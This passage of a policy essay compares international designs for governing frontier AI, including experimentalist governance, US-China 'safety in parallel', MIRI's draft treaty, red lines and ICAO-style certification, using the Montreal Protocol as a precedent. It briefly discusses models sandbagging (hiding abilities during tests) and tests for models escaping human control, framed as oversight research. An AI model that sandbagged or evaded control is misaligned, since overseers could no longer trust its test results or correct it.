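The fullest version of this argument comes from Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia University, and David Victor, who directs a laboratory on international law at the University of California, San Diego. In *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (2016), they accept that governments can bargain directly over common obligations when they understand the problem, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear arsenals. But they argue that bargaining tends to fail when governments don't know what they can achieve or what it will cost. A government that can't tell whether it could keep a promise will try to promise little,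 and if every government is cautious, they may prefer no agreement.

Sabel and Victor's alternative is experimentalist governance. Governments first agree that a problem is urgent, even if they agree on little else, and set a provisional goal. Regulators, companies and others close to the problem then look for solutions in their own ways, but must report the results. Their peers compare those results so that successful methods can spread and failures end early. Governments then tighten, relax or extend the goal based on what they have learned, and the process repeats.

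This approach would suit the study of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One country's testing institute might retrain models to draw out hidden abilities, another might study the models' internal workings, and a third might pay outside researchers to catch models sandbagging. All three could try their methods on the same model, one that an engineer had built with a hidden ability. Within months they would know which methods had found it, whereas a treaty negotiated before the trial might have required a method that failed.

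This freedom could easily become an excuse for inaction. Sabel and Victor therefore want a severe sanction, which they call a penalty default, for anyone who persistently withholds information or refuses to use it in good faith. Their main example is exclusion from a valuable market. They also want a central body to organise the comparisons, which makes their system much stricter than the Paris Agreement.

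Sabel and Victor were quite critical of the Paris Agreement. Two months after governments adopted it, they called the first pledges "a mess". The pledges followed no common format, and nearly all had arrived too late for countries to learn from one another. Sabel and Victor also doubted that the UN could build a strong review system while every decision needed consensus. They wanted governments to report on risky policies that might fail as well as on those they expected to work, and suggested that a few confident countries submit their own policies for review first. The parties have since improved the format, and a 2018 decision requires each government to explain why it considers its contribution fair and ambitious. But Sabel and Victor's later book, *Fixing the Climate*, still describes the agreement as "at best an umbrella" for local experiments.

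Experimentalists see national design mainly as a way to find out what the common rules should be, and they don't necessarily want national differences to last. Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* describes turning successful local solutions into standards for everyone. Sabel and Victor claim the Montreal Protocol, the usual model for common rules, as an experimentalist success. Its expert committees helped governments revise provisional goals as they learned what it would cost to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries could also adjust their commitments, within limits, where no substitute was available yet.

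According to Sabel and Zeitlin, the approach has also become well established in the European Union in fields other than climate policy, such as energy, telecommunications and financial services. They think it suits situations in which nobody knows the solution in advance and no single power can impose one. Both conditions hold for AI. But EU members also share a court and a legislature, which can act when a government stops cooperating, while the United States and China have no such shared institutions.

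A bigger problem is that experimentation is slow, as Sabel and Victor admit. It also depends on being able to survive the failures. A weak climate policy in one country adds a little to global emissions, and others can learn from the mistake. But if a country tries a weak testing policy and one of its companies releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, the damage will spread beyond its borders. Governments could reduce this danger by experimenting only with methods of testing and reporting and forbidding the most dangerous releases everywhere, though that prohibition would itself be a common rule.

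### "AI safety in parallel"

In July 2026, Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the most developed proposal for the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, to each design their own safety measures. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, and their governments had agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. Sheehan judged that a binding agreement "with real teeth" was probably out of reach and proposed "AI safety in parallel" instead.

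Each country would continue to develop AI and decide for itself which risks to test for, what safeguards to require and how to enforce them. Each would do this for its own security, whatever the other did. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be domestic. He thinks it matters much more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things.

The United States and China would share selected information about new threats and about how to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Sheehan's examples are tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape a human operator's control. Each country would have something to offer, since the United States has more experience with this research and China has more experience running a regulatory system. Officials would discuss sensitive matters in the government dialogue, and researchers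 and other non-officials could discuss the rest in what diplomats call Track II talks.

Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better AI, because learning to test for an ability can be close to learning how to create it. Sheehan would share a technique when it improves safety much more than capability. If it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure safety in percentages like these, so officials would have to use judgement. If they thought the details too risky to share, they could discuss their general approach to testing.

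The second purpose of the exchange is for each side to know roughly what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders will tend to assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks a long technical conversation often shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think the talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who will say very little.

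Sheehan would keep bargaining out of the dialogue. If China offered to do more on safety in return for looser American controls on chip exports, he would walk away, because he thinks a government that regulates as a concession will do it half-heartedly. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the September talks did leave out chip export controls. Bessent's plan to share testing methods in November also resembled Sheehan's proposal, but Bessent did not mention any exchange of testing methods after the leaders met.

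The proposal is looser than the Paris Agreement. It has no written pledges, reporting schedule or expert review, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. Although each government would act for its own reasons, the proposal could still change what they do in two ways. Better methods make testing cheaper and more useful, and a government that learns its rival is testing has less reason to skip its own tests.

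Whether that is enough depends on what a country gives up by adopting a safety measure. Some agreements need little enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. An agreement to share a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons comes close to this, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have a pathogen. An agreement to hold back a new model for two months is different, because each side would gain by releasing its model while the other waited. Sheehan's approach can deal with the first case but offers little beyond reassurance in the second.

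Supporters can reply that easy cooperation sometimes leads to harder cooperation. Governments began postwar trade talks with tariff cuts that mostly served their own interests, and didn't create the World Trade Organization, with its binding system for settling disputes, until 1995, almost fifty years later. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

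Some who invoke the Paris model want a tighter arrangement. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, for instance, calls for verification and shared oversight.

### What one country must disclose for another to learn

Another argument for national design is that rivals won't open their laboratories to a common inspector. An inspector who could judge a frontier model properly might also learn how its developer built it, or how to use it in a cyberattack. The Asia Society's analysis notes American concerns about Chinese theft of intellectual property, Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Governments avoid these dangers if each inspects its own companies. But this secrecy also makes it harder for them to learn from one another, which is supposed to be one of the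 main advantages of national design.

If Britain reported only that it had tested whether a model would help with biological weapons and found the model acceptable, a Japanese regulator would learn almost nothing useful. To learn from the test, the regulator would need to know the questions, how long the testers had, whether they could switch off the model's safeguards, and what score they considered dangerous. It would also need to hear about any later incident in which the model gave help that the test had failed to predict. Without those reports, it could copy the test but would not know whether it worked.

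Sabel and Victor's system depends on reports of this kind, particularly about failures. The United States has been moving toward secrecy. The executive order of June 2026 covers models based on a secret benchmark of their cyber capabilities, because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do. In the same month, according to the Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the order.

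It isn't obvious whom the Americans should talk to in China. Several ministries, the security services and a network of technical institutes have an interest in AI risk, but the Asia Society found no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. An earlier dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, had a similar weakness, since both governments sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials. The channel did not survive the change of American administration.

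Secrecy still allows some learning. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has worked with national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under Top Secret conditions. The agency and Anthropic also developed classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests. Other developers are now learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and can build a similar safeguard without seeing the nuclear secrets behind it. But American companies founded the Forum, and sharing a method there is much easier than sharing it with the Chinese government.

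The Asia Society therefore thinks that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the easiest place for the United States and China to start. Both governments have identified these risks in official documents, and neither wants the relevant knowledge to reach third parties. Cyber risks are much harder to discuss because each government regards the other as a likely attacker, yet Washington has concentrated its new evaluation process on them.

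Learning about regulation requires less disclosure. American officials can read China's published rules on registering models without access to any model. To judge whether registration had prevented harm, they would need more information, such as how many models failed and what their developers then changed. A government can report only what it knows, and companies may not have told it much where testing is voluntary.

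Governments could avoid some of these problems by comparing their methods on models built for the purpose, as in the sandbagging example. The United States and China could each show how well its testers find a planted ability without using its best models. They would learn which methods work, but not whether the other country uses them on its own frontier models.

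## The case for one set of binding rules

The case for common rules rests mainly on the belief that one careless AI developer could harm everyone. If that is right, the safety of people in every country depends on the least careful government, and national design lets that government set its own rules.

### Why the least cautious developer matters most

In a hypothetical world with ten frontier developers in ten countries, nine each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the tenth has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95), or about 5.9%. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful developers would lower the total only to 5%, while reducing the tenth developer's risk to 0.1% would lower it to about 1%.

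These numbers are invented, but they show why a careful government might relax its strict rules a little. The rules lower the risk to its citizens by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and they cause its companies to fall behind. Once it relaxes them, other governments have a slightly stronger reason to relax theirs. Supporters of common rules therefore expect the limits that countries set for themselves to drift towards the level of the least cautious country.

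The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, worries most about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The paper concludes that a halt has to cover every country.

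The argument applies to some harms much more than others. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that if France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States doesn't, the harm falls mostly on Americans. They think national standards can work well for problems like this, which arise when people use AI. They have much less confidence in national standards for developing powerful systems, because a country can gain by taking fewer precautions and the resulting danger may spread to others. National rules also tend to exempt a government's own defence work.

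The drift should be weaker where caution requires giving up little, as with the tests for dangerous pathogens that Sheehan wants the United States and China to share.

### Moving to the laxest jurisdiction

Companies can also weaken national rules by leaving, or by threatening to. Suppose a country requires three months of outside testing before a developer may release a model. The developer could set up in a country with no such rule and offer the same model over the internet. The first country would lose the jobs and tax revenue but keep most of the risk. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international prohibitions on dangerous AI, give it as a reason for a treaty.

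A company may not need to move to avoid strict rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral lobbied European regulators to relax their rules on general-purpose AI, arguing that they would stop European firms from catching up. Companies can also divide the work among countries. MIRI's researchers consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Under their draft, each of the three governments would have to prevent the part that happens on its own territory.

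A large market has some protection against arbitrage. The EU's AI Act bars non-compliant AI systems from the EU market, so a developer that wants European customers gains little by moving to Dubai. But the EU can't use market access to regulate a model that a company keeps for its own use or that a foreign army uses. Relocation is also harder for a frontier developer than for most software companies, because it needs enormous data centres and the electricity to run them. Renting chips abroad for a single training run would be easier than moving the whole company, so arbitrage is probably a bigger threat to rules about training than to rules about sales.

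### Telling inspectors what counts as a breach

Common rules can also make violations easier to identify. An inspector who finds that a company spent two days on testing can report a breach if the rules require thirty days, but not if there is only a promise to test "appropriately".

MIRI's researchers cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors. But both sides agreed on what the limit was, so better measurements could help settle the dispute. If the treaty had only required tests to be "reasonably small", they would also have had to argue about what that meant.

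Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that violations are faster to detect when a whole class of activity is banned. If inspectors instead have to separate acceptable uses of computing power from unacceptable ones, they may detect a violation too late to stop it.

A compute threshold offers this kind of precision for AI, but it is only a rough guide to danger. An inspector could be certain that a company had broken the rule without knowing whether its model was dangerous.

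### How the Montreal Protocol works

Supporters of binding rules often cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the layer no matter where in the world people released them.

The original treaty's control schedule required developed countries to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 had consumed 90. Each government chose its own combination of permits, taxes and bans to meet the limits.

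The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Parties later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers. The trade rules also discouraged arbitrage, because a chemical company gained little by moving its factory to a non-party if it couldn't sell the output to parties.

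Developing countries that used very little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India still objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

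The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty through an adjustment, which doesn't require negotiating or ratifying a new treaty. An adjustment needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, although the parties have always reached consensus. Six months after official notification, it binds every party, including any that opposed it. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

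A committee of ten parties handles non-compliance. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can raise a case, and a government can report itself. The committee usually starts by working out a plan and finding help. If that fails, the parties can issue a warning or suspend a country's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties supported international funding for its phase-out but restricted its exports of the chemicals. By the end of 2000, Russia had stopped making CFCs.

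Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although no country had reported making it. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

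### What AI shares with the ozone problem

Industry concentration helped the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when one American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Frontier AI is also concentrated, and the supply of AI chips is even more so. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Governments could therefore copy Montreal's trade restrictions by refusing to sell chips to countries outside an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe another option, proposed by Trager and others, in which an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest.

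Countries could also agree to count chips and computation, as they counted tonnes of CFCs. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, but two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do. And unlike CFCs, a dangerous model can't be detected by sampling the air.

The availability of substitutes is a more serious difference. In 1987 chemical companies had replacements for some uses of CFCs and good prospects of finding others. The treaty gave them a reason to invest by guaranteeing a market for whatever they found, and DuPont expected to sell the new chemicals. People wanted cold food, and it could be kept cold without CFCs. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties added limits on those in 2016.

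Whether restricted AI has a substitute depends on the rule. If a treaty required two months of testing before release, the substitute for an untested model would be a tested one with the same abilities, released slightly later. If a treaty limited capability, a hospital that wanted help reading scans could use a specialised system, but a government that wanted the most capable general-purpose AI for its economy or army would have no substitute.

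The costs and benefits were also unusually favourable for ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that cutting CFCs would save Americans far more than it cost, even if no other country joined in. The United States gave up hardly any military or strategic advantage by signing, so it had little to fear if another country cheated for a few years.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft, published in 2025, would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Under its opening article, governments promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments might never agree on whether a project is trying to build superintelligence, so the parties will assume that it is if it exceeds the agreed limits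 without permission.

The limits on training depend on computation:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to show inspectors all its code and data beforehand, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The upper limit is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models, and officials could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

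The parties would also have to declare their chips. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and make sure it was in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips. The threshold follows from the training limits. A cluster that size, running well, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so anyone using an undeclared one to break the ban would make slow progress. Parties could buy chips from one another, but officials would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement, much as under the Montreal Protocol.

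The limits on research are the most unusual part of the draft. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, just over four years from now a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22, and no inspector would have to approve it. Restricting chips alone would therefore eventually fail. Under the draft, officials would classify research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train as either "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "banned". Governments would have to prohibit people from publishing, teaching or funding banned research. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, few enough for officials to interview many of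 the key people.

If one government suspects another of a violation, the other has five days to explain. An executive council can then demand more monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a party may take "protective actions", which include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks and bombing a data centre. These actions could target a country that never joined, and the other parties would agree not to treat them as aggression.

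The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could order a surprise inspection or find a violation. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The draft lets each country do its own verification and gives it full access to the agreement's data, but if American intelligence found a secret Chinese project, Washington would have to act without the council. An alternative version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of fifteen countries that can order inspections by majority vote. Neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone, which probably makes this version a better treaty but also harder to get them to sign.

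A country could leave with a year's notice, as it can under the Paris Agreement. It would first have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to protective actions afterwards.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow frontier development to continue until auditors found an unacceptable risk. They want it to cover government and military models as well as commercial ones, and they think it would be ineffective without the United States and China.

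The treaty would apply above a compute threshold. Public AI safety institutes such as Britain's would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They could add other measures if compute proved too crude a measure on its own. Some other proposals would let an international laboratory build models that are off limits to everyone else, but this one has no such exemption.

Any model above the threshold would have to pass an audit. The institutes, or other public bodies, would test it during development and at the end, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Developers would have to convince the institutes that the model posed no unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If the developers could not do so, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused.

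Developers would also need audits of their information security and risk management. Accredited private firms could do these audits, as they do in other dangerous industries. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. Governments would check compliance mainly by tracking chips, and each would be responsible for enforcing the rules in its own territory.

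Governments seem more likely to sign this treaty than MIRI's, but its rules are less uniform across countries than they first appear. The treaty would leave the institutes to set the threshold and define unacceptable risk, and its provisions do not explain what happens if the institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues also report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. In practice, an American body would judge American models, and one of the five Chinese organisations that now share an institute's functions would judge Chinese models.

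### The campaign for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is much shorter than either draft and has far more prominent support. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. More than 90 organisations have also joined, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

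The organisers want governments to agree "by the end of 2026" on red lines, meaning things nobody may do with AI or let AI do under any circumstances. They give examples but don't insist on any of them. One would forbid governments from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Another would forbid developers from building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. A treaty would contain the prohibitions, national regulators would license and audit developers, and an international body would check the results.

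The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A short list of prohibitions does require less of governments than a complete set of safety rules, but the examples are not yet precise enough to give inspectors the certainty that supporters want from common rules. For example, developers already use AI to help write code for the next model, and someone would have to decide when that counts as a system significantly improving itself.

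Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline. None of the international agreements they reached in 2026 contains an enforceable list of prohibitions. The campaign's own plan for the end of the year is more modest than its headline demand: governments could by then have started work on a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or issued a joint statement launching treaty talks. Even those steps would leave most of the work for 2027 and beyond.

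The organisers also point out that smaller countries and campaigners have created binding treaties without the great powers, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever others do. A ban on dangerous AI models would help less without the United States and China, because it would not bind the governments whose companies are most likely to build them.

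### The record on powerful weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national design to fail when countries race, but they also doubt that great powers will accept binding limits on AI. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The apparent exceptions are weak because they mostly restricted weapons and defences that seemed to be of little use at the time. The great powers agreed to give up biological weapons in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent. The treaty had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned countries from stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, which few strategists thought useful. A 1972 treaty limited defences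 against ballistic missiles when such defences didn't work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look practical.

Many smaller countries renounced nuclear weapons, but they could often rely on a great power to protect them. The United States and China have no such protector. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reduced their arsenals too, but by then each had enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate, so an extra warhead added little. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point. If each improvement in AI continues to bring a military advantage, countries will still be tempted to cheat.

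Limits might even make a race worse. If one developer pulls far ahead, its rivals may give up, leaving the leader free to be careful. A cap on capability would hold the leader back while the others caught up. Several countries might then be just short of a breakthrough, each tempted to be the first to cheat.

MIRI's researchers offer their own precedents. One is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the great powers agreed to scrap dozens of warships. It is a better example than most because it limited battleships, the most powerful weapons of their time. But navies could still build cruisers and submarines, and Japan left the treaty in 1936. They also cite a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, but armies have many other ways to disable a soldier. The researchers acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can accept certain mechanisms, not that those mechanisms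 will work for AI.

MIRI's researchers mainly reply that superintelligence would not be a weapon, because a country that built it without knowing how to control it would be destroyed along with everyone else. Governments would therefore gain nothing by cheating, and leaders would not need a substitute for what they gave up. The researchers accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. Scholefield and colleagues also think that perceptions of risk may have to change, and they warn that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm.

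This reply works only if leaders think that nobody could control superintelligence. MIRI's researchers themselves write that superintelligence might give its makers unrivalled economic and military power if they could control it. A president who thought that her country's engineers had a good chance of controlling it, and that a rival's might do so first, would see it as a very powerful weapon with no substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues' objection would then apply in full.

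Audits are easier to accept because a government that requires them normally still gets the model. But if an audit went badly, the government would have to stop work on its most capable system, perhaps without knowing whether its rival would do the same.

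## The case for common requirements carried out by national regulators

Some researchers think governments can combine national design with common rules. An agreement could set requirements for every frontier developer and leave each government to enforce them on its own developers by whatever means its legal system allows. No country would have to copy another's laws or let foreign inspectors into its companies.

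Supporters of these mixed designs have to explain how anyone would know whether a national regulator was doing its job. For a model, they mostly look to older industries in which one country's carelessness can kill people in another, especially civil aviation and nuclear power.

### How aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards for aviation but doesn't license airlines or pilots. National regulators do that, and ICAO audits the regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the audits cover eight areas, including a country's aviation laws, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems. ICAO publishes how well each country complies. If a government seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, the auditors can declare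 a "Significant Safety Concern".

ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so other countries impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator falls short. China accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country applies standards at least as strict as ICAO's. A government that wants its airlines to reach the biggest markets therefore has a strong reason to improve its regulator, and other governments often help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train people.

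Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that ICAO's audits work, because ICAO didn't start auditing all its members until 1999, and aircraft and pilot training had improved greatly in the meantime.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

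Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would do for AI roughly what ICAO does for aviation. It would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. It would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking whether each had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them.

As an example, they suggest that countries should have to license models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, which they put at 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure to its regulator before starting. The developer would also need a company licence, which would require showing that its systems were secure. The operator of any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could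 lose it for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. Governments could use other legal mechanisms that met the same standards.

Members would enforce the system through trade by banning imports of products that depend on AI developed in uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If a carmaker used an uncertified country's model in its cars' software, it could not sell the cars to members. This would be much harder to police than an aviation ban, because an official can see which airline has landed but not which model wrote the code in a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to develop further to cover software.

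The most original part of the proposal addresses governments' reluctance to enforce the rules. Punishing another country also burdens the government that does it, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues would make the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that stopped applying them could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. However, this version would be harder to launch. If one or two of the largest markets left, other members might have little reason to keep their bans, and the system could break down.

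Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them, which would save them the cost of building a regulator. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his inspectors to a lift company's. Blix said people might not trust a lift if the sign inside showed that the owner of the house had inspected it. The comparison is awkward for the rest of the proposal, under which the United States and China would inspect their own companies and the international body would only check the inspectors.

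The proposal also leaves out anything governments build directly for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues think arms control would take much longer to negotiate, and that companies do most frontier development anyway. But a government could exempt a project from the agreement by moving it into a military programme.

### What the certifier could see

An aviation regulator can send an inspector aboard any airliner in its country. Many AI regulators have no comparable power. CAISI, the American testing centre, relies on developers' cooperation. A certifier could confirm that a country had a law, that its regulator employed 200 people and that companies had filed their reports on time. If a company had left its worst test result out of the report, the regulator might not find out, and the certifier would be even less likely to. Crashes eventually expose bad oversight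 in aviation, but bad oversight of AI may go unnoticed while a dangerous model stays inside a laboratory.

Trager and colleagues limit the certifier's access so that its inspectors can't carry a developer's secrets to a rival country. They want national regulators to act as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. This firewall would also make it harder for the certifier to discover that a regulator was incompetent or protecting a national champion.

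Supporters of common requirements reply that many standards don't involve secrets. For example, a tester can find out whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack without knowing how its developer trained it. They add that officials can estimate how efficient the newest algorithms are, without seeing them, by comparing models' test scores with the computation used to train them.

For more sensitive matters, Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to consider material from national intelligence services. It had staff sign non-disclosure agreements, let only a few see the material, and punished leaks. Some governments could brief only the director general and a few others. An AI organisation could do the same, or consider a standard that a government recommended without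 explaining its technical reasons. A country that didn't want to share what it knew could also run its own assessments of foreign regulators, as the FAA does.

Trager and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the problem without solving it. The measures would do more to help the organisation write good standards than to help it recognise a bad regulator. The FAA can insist on assessing foreign regulators because airlines from those countries want to land in the United States, but a Chinese developer with no American customers has no similar reason to want Beijing to admit an American assessor.

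A stricter certifier could refuse a certificate when a regulator cannot see enough of what developers are doing. It could require every member to give its regulator the legal power to enter laboratories and test unreleased models. The United States would currently fail that standard, because developers there give the government access voluntarily. The organisation would then have to tell its members to stop buying American AI, which few of them could manage without.

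### Agreeing on the details later

Certification also needs standards, and Trager and colleagues would begin only once governments had agreed on minimum ones. A framework convention is a way to start earlier. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, define it as a treaty that starts with general duties, which governments make specific in later agreements, usually called protocols. The first text normally sets out the treaty's aims and some broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" against a problem. It also creates a regular meeting of the parties and a permanent staff to organise the next negotiation.

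The Council of Europe's AI treaty is called a framework convention too, but a country outside the group that negotiated it can join only if every party agrees. Villalobos and Maas want a separate convention that any country could join.

They see two main advantages. First, a broad convention could stop AI law from splitting in two. They feared that the United States and its allies would write a treaty on model safety while China led a group of poorer countries in writing another on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects and give each side a reason to stay. The split looks more likely now than when they wrote, with separate groups of governments forming around Paris and Shanghai.

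The other advantage of a framework is that it gives governments time to learn, which supporters of national design also want. If governments write a detailed treaty in a hurry, they may be stuck with it for decades, because treaties with many parties are very hard to amend. A framework lets them commit to the subject now and write the precise rules when they know more.

The danger is that the precise rules never arrive, or arrive too late to matter. Villalobos and Maas compared when some well-known frameworks took effect with when the agreements that followed them did:

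| Framework | Later agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | 21 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

The ozone negotiators moved quickly partly because industry expected to have substitutes for CFCs soon. An AI protocol that took as long as Kyoto would be useless if it relied on the technical assumptions of the original convention. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in eleven years.

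Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework convention when they are already deadlocked. The protocol then has to settle the dispute they avoided. Some governments will also treat the convention's vague minimum as all that anyone can ask of them. The result can be an "empty institution", which holds meetings and publishes reports but regulates very little.

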